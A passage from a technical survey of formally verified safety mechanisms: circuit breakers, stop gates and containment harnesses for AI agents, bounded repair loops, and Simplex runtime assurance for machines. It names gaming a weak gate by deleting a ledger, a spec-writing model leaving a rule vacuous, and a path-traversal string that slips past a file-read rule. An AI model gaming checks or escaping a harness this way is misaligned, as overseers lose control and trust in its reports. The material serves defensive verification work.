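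Every decision in this run agrees with the twelve-case table. The problem is that the breaker permits a call before the call starts and cannot revoke that permission.

Hakamian and colleagues could have changed the design, but the usual descriptions of a circuit breaker don't include any way to stop a call that already has permission. They weakened the requirement instead:

calls made while half-open ≤ *k* + *N*

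where *k* is the limit on probes and *N* is the number of threads. With one probe and 30 threads, up to 31 calls could reach a service that is supposed to be getting one.

In many systems a timeout gives a much better bound. If every call ends within *T* seconds of getting permission, and *T* is shorter than the cooldown, all the old calls have ended before the breaker becomes half-open. The TLA+ model does not include this timing assumption. The assumption can also fail, because a timeout usually starts when the call is sent, and a thread may stall between getting permission and sending the call.

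The distinction matters for diagnosing real faults. Lightrun's *In extreme concurrent situation permittedNumberOfCallsInHalfOpenState isn't working properly* reproduces a July 2020 report about Resilience4j, to which Hakamian added the TLA+ counterexample that December. In the user's log, calls timed out after one second and the cooldown lasted ten, so no call from before the trip should still have been running when the breaker first became half-open. About a second after that change, nine calls timed out within five milliseconds. The flaw in the switch to half-open, which another user traced the following year, fits this log better than leftover calls do. The weakened requirement would not have exposed that flaw, because with ten threads and one probe it allows eleven calls, and only ten went through.

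The number of threads can also change without any change to the breaker. A new release might raise it from 5 to 50, which raises the bound from 6 calls to 51. In an agent, the model may set how many tool calls run in parallel, so the number can change from one task to the next. Hakamian and colleagues found that the documentation of three breaker libraries didn't explain the consequences of having many active threads. One of the libraries, Hystrix, lets developers limit the number.

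Hakamian and colleagues then tested Hystrix with a database behind it, a ten-second cooldown and up to 30 threads. At about 12 requests per second, the queue of database processes waiting for the processor dropped to zero whenever the breaker opened. At more than 50 requests per second, the queue was above zero for most of the time the breaker was open. They take this as confirmation that the breaker is sensitive to the number of threads. The experiment is fairly weak support for the checker's counterexample, because it raised the total load along with the number of threads and measured the open state, whereas the counterexample concerns the half-open state.

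Where the threads can't be limited, they suggest monitoring how often the breaker trips and closes, and limiting the rate of requests at the service itself. The rate limit works even when the assumptions behind the breaker have failed, because it doesn't depend on the caller.

They found a similar hidden assumption in Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages on several machines. In a test with three machines, all three failed, and the most recent leader came back without the latest messages. The other two still had those messages intact, but during recovery they deleted their copies to match the leader.

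### A probe that never returns

Even with the in-flight flag, the breaker can get stuck if the probe hangs. Suppose the agent's lookup goes out as the probe at 41 seconds and the network drops the connection, so that neither a reply nor an error ever arrives. At 45 seconds the ticket system is healthy again. The breaker remains half-open with a probe in flight, so it refuses every later call, as the table requires. All four proved properties hold, but the agent can never use the ticket system again. The liveness property from the background section doesn't catch this, because it applies only to an open breaker, and this one was already half-open when the ticket system recovered. The property has to cover every breaker that isn't closed: □((¬closed ∧ □ healthy) → ◇ closed). The run with the hung probe violates this version.

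In a TLA+ model, an engineer can exclude this run with a fairness condition. Weak fairness means that a step that stays possible forever must eventually happen. If the engineer assumes weak fairness for the step "the probe finishes", no probe can hang in the model, so this run no longer blocks the proof. The assumption doesn't change the real network, which can still lose a reply.

A timeout fixes the program itself. After *T* seconds without a result, the breaker counts the probe as failed, clears the flag and starts a new cooldown. The proof then rests only on the assumption that the computer's own timer eventually fires, which is far more reasonable than assuming that a remote service always answers.

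With a timeout, one can also work out how long recovery takes. Let *C* be the cooldown and *W* the longest wait for the agent's next call, and assume that a healthy service always answers successfully within *T*. In the worst case, the service recovers just after a doomed probe has gone out. The breaker waits *T* for that probe, *C* for the cooldown, *W* for another call and up to *T* for its result:

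time to close ≤ 2*T* + *C* + *W*

With a 10-second timeout, a 30-second cooldown and a call at least every 5 seconds, the breaker closes within 55 seconds of the service's recovery.

After the timeout, the breaker stops waiting for the old probe, but that probe may still be running when the breaker sends the next one. If so, two probes are in progress, which violates □(*n* ≤ 1) if *n* counts all running probes. The property holds only if *n* counts just the probes that the breaker is still waiting for. Overlapping lookups are harmless, but a payment used as a probe needs the idempotency key described earlier.

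Resilience4j offers a time limit on the half-open state, but Apache Camel's *Resilience4j Configuration* gives its default as 0, which makes the breaker wait until all the permitted calls have completed. A developer who keeps the default relies on another timeout to end a hung call.

A breaker may stay half-open even after its probe finishes. Developers can configure a breaker to ignore certain errors, such as "customer not found", which don't indicate a fault in the service. Lightrun's *CircuitBreaker will stuck in HALF_OPEN when the last request throw ignored exception* describes a Resilience4j breaker that stayed half-open because its last probe ended in such an error and the probe's permission was never released. So the fairness condition has to cover both the reply to the probe and the breaker's recording of the result.

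The wait *W* can also be infinite. In Lightrun's *How to close circuit in run-time?*, a team had stopped sending messages through one of its breakers while it was open. With no calls to act as probes, the breaker stayed open in production and set off a permanent alert. Resilience4j can be set to make a breaker half-open automatically after the cooldown, but the breaker would still need a successful call before it could close. With a separate health check, like the one in Microsoft's guide, recovery doesn't depend on the agent's own calls.

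### Later machine-checked stops

Researchers have more recently checked whole stopping mechanisms for AI systems, and have looked more closely at whether the check itself could fail. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) modelled a supervisor that can pause or kill an agent. The model has 291 reachable states, and in all of them the agent takes no action in any time step after the stop takes effect. Soni also built a broken version in which an action escapes the stop, and the checker rejected it, as required, with an eight-step counterexample. The project's tests include this broken version, so they would fail if someone accidentally made the checker accept everything.

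To keep the code consistent with the model, Soni replays records of runs through the model and blocks a release if the model rejects any of them. The model accepted a million legal runs and rejected one that Soni had deliberately made illegal. The million runs were synthetic, so they give little evidence about situations nobody thought to generate.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) also uses broken versions to check software that saves an agent's workflow and resumes it later. It restates its requirements for two faulty rules, and the proof checker Verus rejects both. One is a recovery rule whose result depends on the order of events. Someone has to start these checks by hand, whereas Soni's are part of the routine run.

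*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) goes further by checking simultaneous calls, which Kani cannot handle. Khan's gate holds an agent's actions while a person decides whether to approve them. A model checker explored up to 75 million states of the gate's central logic, and a tool called Loom tested the deployed Rust code under different thread orderings. Khan also ran the model and the code side by side for 12 million operations and found no divergence. Khan calls this evidence, not proof, that the code matches the model.

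All of Khan's requirements are safety properties. Khan deliberately omits the liveness requirement that every held action eventually gets a decision, so a gate that holds an action forever would pass. Vanlightly (2023), in *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 1)*, observes that safety properties get most of the attention because they are easy to write and check, but would not trust a specification without a liveness property.

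Tools have also been slower to support liveness proofs. In 2018 Thomas Leonard used TLA+ to prove that a protocol for sending data between virtual machines never alters the data, but he could only outline a proof that the data eventually arrives. *Proving liveness with TLA* (Leonard, 2026) uses the same protocol to test newly added support for machine-checked liveness proofs.

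## Proofs that an agent cannot skip its gate and that recovery ends

Proofs about the breaker itself don't establish that every action passes through it or that a whole task ever finishes recovering. A task with several steps can keep sending work back for repair forever, even if every step stays within its own retry limit. Two papers from 2026 prove results about the whole harness, not only the breaker's decision function.

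### An agent that may choose anything

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) assume nothing about which actions the model chooses, whereas most safety methods for agents try to improve those choices. They write their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the model as a procedure with no body that returns an action to the harness. Dafny must therefore allow for every value the procedure could return, a technique that verification researchers call "havoc".

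The harness accepts only actions of a fixed type. For a support agent, these might be reading a file, calling a tool and finishing. The type fixes the form of an action but not its details, so "read a file" can include any path, even the path to the computer's password file. The proof applies equally whether the model picks that path by mistake, because of instructions hidden in a customer's email, or as part of a plan to escape. A more capable model still has the same set of actions to choose from.

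All the safety therefore has to come from how the harness responds. Moon and Varshney write the policy as a condition on each step:

Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*)

Here *s* is the state before the step, *a* is the action the model chose, *e* is what the harness then does to the outside world, and *s′* is the state afterwards. A refusal is an event *e* with no effect. A breaker's rule fits this form: if the breaker is open in *s* and the cooldown is still running, *e* must be a refusal. A requirement that the model be truthful does not fit, because it depends on what the model's words mean.

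### Matching the program to the policy

Moon and Varshney describe two machines. The abstract machine holds only what the policy needs, such as which files the agent has read and how many steps it has taken. The concrete machine describes the framework's own loop in more detail, including the history of the run. The proof has to establish four things:

- The abstract machine obeys its policy at every step, whatever actions the model chooses.
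- The two machines start in matching states.
- Whenever their states match and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step with the same action and a matching event, after which their states match again.
- If the abstract step obeys its policy, the matching concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

The soundness theorem shows that every step of the concrete machine obeys the policy, whatever model chooses the actions. The proof constructs an abstract run to match an arbitrary run of the concrete machine. The two runs start in matching states, and each concrete step has a corresponding abstract step with the same action, so the abstract run can continue for as long as the concrete one does. The abstract run obeys its policy at every step, and the last condition implies that the concrete run does too.

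If a programmer adds a shortcut that skips the path check when the agent retries a read after a timeout, the concrete machine can take a step that reads the password file. The abstract machine has no matching step because its rules never allow that read, so the third condition fails and Dafny rejects the proof.

The theorem requires every concrete step to match an abstract step, but it does not require the framework to do everything the policy allows, so a framework that blocks every action would satisfy it.

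### PocketFlow and what remains trusted

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework for building agents. PocketFlow represents an agent's work as a graph. It runs one node, then follows the edge whose label matches the action that the node returned. The interface they verified has four kinds of action, and the policy has three rules:

- The agent may read only files inside its workspace folder.
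- It may call only tools on a list of allowed tools.
- It may take another step only while it is below its step limit.

Dafny proved that the modelled framework satisfies all three, and compiled the verified code into Python. When the researchers gave the compiled program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

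The guarantee for a deployed agent depends on every outside effect available to the agent passing through the typed interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. It extends the assumption that every action passes through the breaker to the whole harness. The proof does not establish effect exclusivity. If one of the agent's tools can start a program with its own network connection, that program's messages never appear in the model as events. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, which restricts what its process can do at the operating-system level.

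A broad tool weakens the guarantee even if effect exclusivity holds. If the allowed tools include a command line, an agent can delete a database through it without breaking the rule about tools. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how narrow an interface the developer chooses.

Several other components must still be trusted, including the policy itself, the definition of which states and events match, Dafny's checker and compiler, and the code that turns the model's raw output into typed actions. The method's main attraction is that the proof does not depend on trusting the model, its training or its prompt. The concrete machine leaves out timing and simultaneous calls, so the proof would not cover a bug like the one that let ten probes through Resilience4j at once.

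Even a short policy can allow what it was meant to prevent. The published rule on reading files requires each path to start with the workspace folder. If the check only compares text and nothing resolves the path first, the agent could request /work/tickets/../../etc/passwd. This path starts with /work/tickets, but each ".." moves up one folder, so the operating system would open /etc/passwd. The theorem would still hold, because it guarantees only that the rule is enforced as written.

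A rule can also hold because it has nothing to check. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the formal descriptions and proofs, using a template with fields for files read and tools called. One of their two test agents retrieved documents from an approved list, but the template had no field for documents. When the model writing the description could see the agent's source code, it left the list of tool calls permanently empty. The rule "every tool call is on the allowed list" then held trivially, and nothing restricted the documents. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three automated checks meant to catch weak specifications.

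When the AI could not see the source code, it recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule did restrict which documents the agent could read. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each rule applies to something in at least one reachable state.

### When repair never ends

Proving that recovery ends requires a different argument. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, build a harness from units that each have a worker, a gate and a budget. The worker is an AI agent that attempts a step of the task. The gate is a separate program that inspects the result, and the budget limits the number of attempts. The gate never receives the worker's account of what it did, and the worker may not change the gate's code.

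One such loop ends because its attempt counter starts at 0, rises by 1 with each attempt and never falls, so a loop with a limit of *m* makes at most *m* attempts. The proof assumes that every call to the worker and the gate eventually returns. As with a hung probe, an engineer needs a timeout to make that assumption reasonable.

The argument fails when a later step can reopen an earlier one. Suppose an agent exports customer records, converts them to a new format and loads them into a database. The load fails because the export left out a column. Retrying the load cannot fix this, so the harness has to go back to the export and repeat every step that depends on it. Those steps may have used up their attempts, so they need new ones. But restoring attempts lowers the counters, and the argument depends on the counters only rising.

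Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the danger with two nodes that repair each other. For example, node P could write a program and node Q could write its tests. If P fails, it triggers Q to write new tests, and if Q fails, it triggers P to write a new program. Each node may trigger only one repair, but this limit resets whenever the node runs again.

| Event | Repairs P has left | Repairs Q has left |
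|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 1 | 1 |
| Q fails and sends P back, which restores P's allowance | 1 | 0 |
| P fails and sends Q back, which restores Q's allowance | 0 | 1 |
| Q fails and sends P back, which restores P's allowance | 1 | 0 |

The last row has the same numbers as the second, so the cycle can repeat forever. Each node has at least one repair left whenever it orders one.

The paper attributes the endless run to the per-node repair limits, but the run also depends on restoring them. If each node had one repair for its whole lifetime, this run would end after two repairs. The paper's formal rules allow a node to send work back only to a step it depends on, so two nodes cannot repair each other directly. A failing node could still restore its own repair allowance indefinitely, because it depends on the step it sends work back to and so runs again after that step does.

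### One repair budget for the whole run

Bhardwaj and colleagues give the whole run a single repair budget, *R*, that nothing restores. If node *v* may make *m*ᵥ attempts each time it runs, then

total attempts ≤ (*R* + 1) × Σ *m*ᵥ

Suppose exporting, converting and loading each have a limit of four attempts, and *R* is 2. One pass through the three steps uses at most 12 attempts. The first pass and two repairs therefore use at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts, a limit an operator can calculate before the run starts.

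To prove that the run ends, Bhardwaj and colleagues track two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left. The example starts at (2, 12). Each attempt lowers the second number. A repair always lowers the first and may raise the second back to 12. The pairs are compared by their first numbers, and by their second only if the first are equal, so (1, 12) is smaller than (2, 0). Every attempt and every repair therefore makes the pair smaller, and a pair of non-negative whole numbers cannot keep getting smaller forever.

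The run reaches 36 attempts if exporting and converting succeed only on the fourth attempt in all three passes, and loading fails all four attempts in the first two passes and succeeds on the last attempt in the third. If loading sends work back only to the conversion, exporting happens only in the first pass and the maximum drops to 12 + 8 + 8 = 28. The paper uses the looser formula because an operator can calculate it without tracing which steps depend on which.

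The repair count must also survive a crash. If the harness keeps it only in memory, each restart resets it to zero and the run can keep repairing without limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues store it in the run's permanent log. When they removed this safeguard to see whether their tests would detect its absence, the test never finished.

An earlier proposal, Graph Harness, avoided the problem by never reopening a finished step. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow reopening, which introduces the factor *R* + 1. Their theorem excludes time spent waiting for a person's approval and does not guarantee that the task will succeed. In one run, the agent returned nothing because of a configuration error, and the loop used up its attempts and stopped, as proved.

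They also found that their own software did not properly enforce its time limits. All 69 task definitions in their catalogue set a maximum running time, but the program checked elapsed time only between attempts. One task with a limit of 120 seconds spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt before an unrelated default stopped it. Enforcing the limits showed that 65 of the tasks allowed only 60 seconds in total for up to ten attempts, although a real agent's median attempt took 48.3 seconds. The tests had missed both faults because their stand-in for an agent took only about 0.4 seconds.

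### How good is the gate?

Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that a run never counts as finished just because an agent says so. If the whole run ends as "done", its log contains a passing verdict from the gate for every node. The proof follows from the short procedure that runs each loop. Only one line can return "done", and that line requires a "pass" verdict from the gate, which the procedure has already written to the log. No condition in the procedure depends on the worker's own claim.

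The theorem guarantees that a gate's checks passed, but the value of that guarantee depends on what the gate checks. In one task in the catalogue, an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both checks, so an agent could pass on its first attempt by deleting the accounts. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the gate did not check for deletions.

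To measure how often gates make such mistakes, Bhardwaj and colleagues took finished work that a gate had accepted, damaged it and submitted it again. This exposed 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. The paper describes all 47 as checks that pass when the thing they check is missing, but its own breakdown is more mixed:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| The gate accepted damaged work | 20 |
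| The gate still accepted damaged work after a partial fix | 14 |
| The gate reported that it could not judge, when it should have rejected the work | 11 |
| The gate rejected good work | 2 |

A gate also interferes with recovery if it wrongly reports that it cannot judge a worker's output. If a worker produces an unreadable file, the gate should reject it so that the worker can try again. If the gate's own reference data is unreadable, another attempt cannot help and the run should stop. The two errors can look identical, so the harness tells them apart by checking whether the worker was responsible for the file. Before the fixes, 24 checkers mistook the first error for the second and ended runs that could have recovered.

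After repairing the gates, the researchers found no false accepts among 209 damaged samples. Of these, 171 came from crude operations such as emptying a file or replacing its contents with filler. The other 38 came from five AI agents that knew each task's purpose but not how its gate worked. By the usual statistical calculation, the false-accept rate is below about 1.8 percent. But the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to find and fix the defects, so the result mostly shows that the gates had no known defects left.

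They then left the gates unchanged and tested them on a new kind of damage that kept a document's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such samples, or 23.3 percent. One accepted a data-processing agreement with all the required headings and no text under them. The researchers had already fixed this flaw in a gate for operating manuals, but not in three similar gates.

The first count was 21 of 67, but seven of those 21 samples were not defective. One task, for example, required that tests contain no fixed waiting times, and emptying the tests had removed those too. Excluding the seven leaves 14 of 60, or 23 percent. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 14.4 to 35.4 percent. The figure applies only to this kind of damage, so it does not mean that 23 percent of the work these gates approve is bad.

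Allowing more retries makes a weak gate more dangerous, because each retry is another chance for bad work to be accepted. Suppose an agent keeps producing bad work and each attempt independently has a 23.3 percent chance of passing. Over four attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.767⁴, or about 65 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since these gates always return the same result for the same file, but an agent that changes its work after every rejection may eventually produce a version that passes.

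Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a second gate, and requiring both gates to accept, can never raise the rate of false accepts, even if the second gate is an unreliable AI model. The second gate can raise the rate of false rejections, which use up attempts and may stop a task that was in fact complete.

### Translating requirements into formal rules

Other systems check an agent's actions against rules while it runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such systems and related methods. AgentSpec gives developers a small language for writing rules, and blocks or redirects an action that breaks one. Its guarantee covers those rules and the current action, not the whole plan. VeriGuard generates a policy as code, proves before deployment that the code meets a formal specification, and then uses the code to monitor the agent. Experiments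 must test separately whether agents still complete their tasks when a monitor blocks some of their actions.

All these methods need someone to state the requirement formally. Dantas and colleagues consider this the main bottleneck, because a proof about a mistranslated rule gives false assurance. Developers increasingly ask AI models to do the translation, but the review reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from plain language into a formal planning language preserved the original meaning.

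*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can translate a description such as "three blocks, stacked into two towers", together with a goal, into PDDL, a language that planning software can read. A program then checks whether the result describes the same problem as a correct version, even if the objects have different names. GPT-4o scored 24.8 percent without examples, and a smaller model trained for the task scored 34.2 percent.

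Of GPT-4o's translations, 94.4 percent described a problem that a planner could solve, but nearly three quarters of those described the wrong problem. A developer who checked only that the planner found a solution would have accepted them. The low share of correct translations partly reflects strict marking. The models often added object types that the benchmark's version of the problem did not use, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error. The percentages are also for planning problems, so they are not error rates for safety rules.

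Both models are from 2024, and later results vary widely with the task. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) let GPT-4.1 mini correct its translations up to twice after automatic feedback. On Planetarium problems, 26.7 percent of the final translations kept the original meaning, or 41.7 percent if the model first saw an example. On AutoPlanBench, whose descriptions follow the formal problem closely, 84.2 percent did so without an example and 71.4 percent with one. Translations by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also often passed the automatic checks but matched the reference versions less reliably.

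Asking another AI to check the meaning did not solve the problem. Rosa and colleagues used a model as a critic and compared 24 of its verdicts with their own judgments, and 13 matched. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones.

An example in *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small mistranslation can leave a gap in a formal rule. The system uses a model to turn a user's request into formal rules and to extract some of the facts from an agent's actions. A solver then checks the facts against the rules. In the example, a user planning a trip to Paris says that the hotel booking must start on the day the flight arrives, but the formal rule requires check-in on or after that date. The rule correctly rejects the agent's booking, which starts on March 15 for a flight that arrives on March 16. However, it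 would accept a booking that starts on March 20, which would leave the traveler without a room for four nights. Testing the rule on a booking that starts too late would have exposed the error.

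## Proofs for machines: switching from a learned controller to a safe one

In a moving machine, a breaker has to hand control to a fallback controller instead of just blocking commands. Many designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller, now often a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions and needs no proof. The fallback is simple enough to analyse and may do no more than brake. A switching rule determines at regular intervals which of the two has control.

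Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene, and the hard part is working out when the instructor no longer can.

### The switching rule and its proof

The rule must switch to the fallback before failure becomes unavoidable, so checking that nothing has gone wrong yet is not enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed, but no controller can save it. The rule therefore needs a set *S* of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. *S* must contain no failure states, and if the machine starts in *S*, the fallback must keep it there.

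At each check, the rule switches to the fallback if any command the advanced controller might give before the next check could take the machine out of *S* or cause a failure in that time. Otherwise the advanced controller keeps control.

The proof is an induction over the checks:

1. The machine starts in *S*.
2. Suppose it is in *S* at some check. If the advanced controller keeps control, even its worst command leaves the machine in *S* at the next check. If the fallback takes over, the machine stays in *S* because of how *S* was chosen.
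3. The machine is therefore in *S* at every check, and it never fails in between.

Like Moon and Varshney's proof for agents, this one assumes nothing about how the AI chooses its actions. Engineers can retrain or replace the advanced controller without redoing the proof, provided the new controller cannot give commands outside the range the proof covers.

If the rule receives the next command before the machine carries it out, it can check that command instead of assuming the worst possible one. Most commands are safer than the worst case, so the advanced controller can keep control for longer.

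### A braking car

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and the fallback brakes as hard as it can. With a gap *d*, a speed *v* and a braking strength *b*, the car can stop in time if *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*), so this inequality defines *S*. If the car can accelerate at up to *a* and the checks are *T* seconds apart, the advanced controller may keep control only if

*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

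The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. For a car at 20 m/s that can accelerate at 2 m/s² and checks every 0.2 seconds, the numbers are:

| | Dry road (brakes at 5 m/s²) | Wet road (brakes at 2.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the next check | 4.04 m | 4.04 m |
| Highest speed at the next check | 20.4 m/s | 20.4 m/s |
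| Distance then needed to stop | 41.6 m | 83.2 m |
| Gap below which the rule must switch | 45.7 m | 87.3 m |

If engineers set the rule for a dry road and the road is wet, the fallback takes over about 45.7 m from the obstacle and the car hits it at about 13 m/s (47 km/h). The proof is still valid, but it assumes the car brakes at 5 m/s², and on the wet road the car brakes at half that rate.

The engineers could assume a wet road at all times, but on dry days the fallback would then take over 41.6 m earlier than necessary. If false trips are frequent, a human driver or pilot may turn the protection off. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements for Auto GCAS, a system that pulls fighter jets up before they hit the ground. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot expected that a single false pull-up would lead pilots to turn it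 off.

Another option is to prove the property for every braking strength within a range. The proof then depends on the range being wide enough, which is usually safer than assuming one exact value. Measuring the road's grip while driving would allow a tighter limit, but the proof would then depend on the sensor.

The proof also assumes a limit on the time between checks. If the computer stalls and 1.2 seconds pass between two checks, the car in the example needs 75.6 m to stop on a dry road.

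Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, divide one computer into two isolated virtual machines. One runs the neural network, and the other runs the switching rule and the fallback controller. Only the second machine can drive the motors, so the network's commands cannot bypass the rule. The rule also switches to the fallback if the network's next command is late.

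The design was tested on a balancing pendulum, whose control loop had to finish within 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured loops took 3.98 milliseconds, leaving a margin of only 0.02 milliseconds. In a second test, a cardboard box was thrown in front of a rover, and the design issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

The switching rule for their pendulum also leaves out a step of the proof. It checks whether the pendulum is in *S* now, but not whether it will be in *S* after the next command. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs this prediction. They left it out to save computing time, since their estimate of *S* was cautious and no problem had occurred in their experiments. That may well be reasonable for a pendulum in a laboratory, but the evidence that the rule works then comes from testing rather than from the induction.

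### Proving the plan instead of the fallback

Finding *S* is often the hardest part of the work. For a complicated machine, engineers may have a fallback that works well but that they cannot prove safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking individual plans while the machine runs:

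1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that starts with this command and ends in a condition that is safe to stay in, such as standing still.
3. A checker works out where the plan would lead.
4. If the plan is safe throughout, the checker stores it and the machine carries out its first command.
5. If the plan is unsafe or arrives too late, the machine carries out the next command of the plan already in storage.

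The car might have stored the plan "continue for 0.2 seconds, then brake to a stop". If the next plan fails the check, the car starts braking. The induction is now about the stored plan, which is safe at the start. The checker replaces it only with another safe plan, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. Both controllers can be wrong without affecting the proof, which depends on the checker, its model of the machine and the first plan.

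A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. They show that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if it gives only commands from which the machine can recover, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts that plan.

The design was tested on simulated groups of F-16s that start around a circle and fly toward its center. It had to keep the planes at least 1,500 feet apart. The fallback used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of that system had considered only two aircraft.

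| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Unsafe (two aircraft collided) | 1,500.5 ft |

Both versions were safe with four aircraft, but the networks alone caused much larger detours. With fifteen, the planes formed something like a roundabout without being programmed to.

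The half-foot margin in the last case is possible because the checker and the simulated planes used the same flight model. Real aircraft would need extra room for wind and model errors, as well as more computing power. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one at a time would take about 16 seconds, but the design chooses new commands every two seconds. If a check is late, the planes stay safe by following the stored plan, but if checks are usually late, the advanced controller rarely flies.

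A checker can allow for uncertainty by computing every position the machine might reach, not just one path. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about 2 milliseconds in a smaller test with seven robots. Musau and colleagues used a similar method on a one-tenth-scale model racing car. Their rule switches to the fallback if the car's possible positions overlap with an obstacle or with those of another car. They assume the other car keeps its speed and direction for the short period they look ahead, so if it swerves, its computed positions may be wrong even though the computation was correct.

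### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off until a person turned it back on. This is safe, but a machine on a long task would have to finish under a fallback controller that may only be able to stop it.

Switching to the safe controller requires knowing only what the worst command could do in one period, but deciding whether it is worth switching back requires predicting what the advanced controller will do next, which the proof was designed to avoid. If the advanced controller has just driven towards a wall, it may well do so again from almost the same position, so the two controllers can alternate rapidly if the rule returns control as soon as the next period is safe.

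This alternation, which engineers call chatter, does not by itself break the induction, since every step allows for either controller. But a rover could move back and forth in front of an obstacle forever, staying safe but never getting past it. Chatter also wears out motors and makes the ride unpleasant. *S* is also often an approximation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, note that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable alone.

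Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, therefore require stronger evidence for switching back than for staying with the advanced controller. They tested this on a simulated rover and a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Later designs also use a stricter limit, a minimum time or a person:

| Machine | Switches to the fallback when | Switches back when |
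|---|---|---|
| Rover (Phan and colleagues) | At top speed, the next command would leave less than 0.41 m to an obstacle | The nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away |
| Artificial pancreas (Phan and colleagues) | The next dose could make blood sugar fall too low even if the pump then stopped | A simulation of the neural network predicts no new switch soon |
| Pendulum (Nesti and colleagues) | An instability score reaches 1 | The score falls below 0.1 |
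| Rover (Nesti and colleagues) | An obstacle enters the innermost zone and the rover stops | A person acknowledges the stop |
| Delivery robot (Jäger and colleagues) | The robot leaves the region where the fallback can reliably recover | It is back in the region and at least 12.45 seconds have passed |

The 12.45 seconds work like a breaker's cooldown, and returning control to the learned controller is a kind of probe. Unlike a trial payment, this probe does no harm if it fails, as long as the switching rule stays active and its assumptions hold.

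Phan and colleagues also use the time under the fallback to retrain the neural network. While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing commands, which the rover doesn't carry out, and it receives a large penalty for any that would have taken the rover out of *S*. The rover made 10,000 simulated runs, 456 of which involved a switch to the fallback, and this produced about 71,000 updates to the network. They then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points. Runs with a command that would have triggered a switch fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less.

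The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller when they are elsewhere. Safety does not depend on the improvement, because the switching rule is no less strict with the retrained network than with the old one.

### When the measured robot left the analysed region

Jäger and colleagues built their delivery robot for a sidewalk about 2 m wide, so it must stay within 1 m of its planned path. They simulated the fallback controller from 11,907 starting positions on each of 100 random paths, about 1.19 million runs, to find out where it could recover. In the runs that started in the region they chose, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path. They moved the switching limit 0.05 m further in to allow for one control period.

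They then tested the design in a simulator with a neural network whose training they had deliberately cut short. On a track with square corners, the network alone strayed up to 2.75 m from the path. With switching, the largest deviation was 0.936 m, within the 1 m limit but well over the 0.681 m that the analysis predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the sharp corners, which created situations that their random paths had not covered. The sidewalk was wide enough for the error, but the robot would have broken a 0.8 m limit even with the switching rule working as designed.

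The same tests raise the question of what the neural network adds. These are the results for the fully trained network on the square track:

| Controller | Average speed | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Fallback alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Both, with switching | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |

The combination was safer than the network alone, but it was no faster than the fallback and strayed further. The 12.45-second wait before switching back to the network helps explain this. In that time, the robot covers about 6.2 m at the fallback's top speed of 0.5 m/s, and the straight stretches between corners were only 7.5 or 10 m long. On a gently curving track, the combination was about 9 percent faster than the fallback and slightly more accurate.

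### Several switches in one machine

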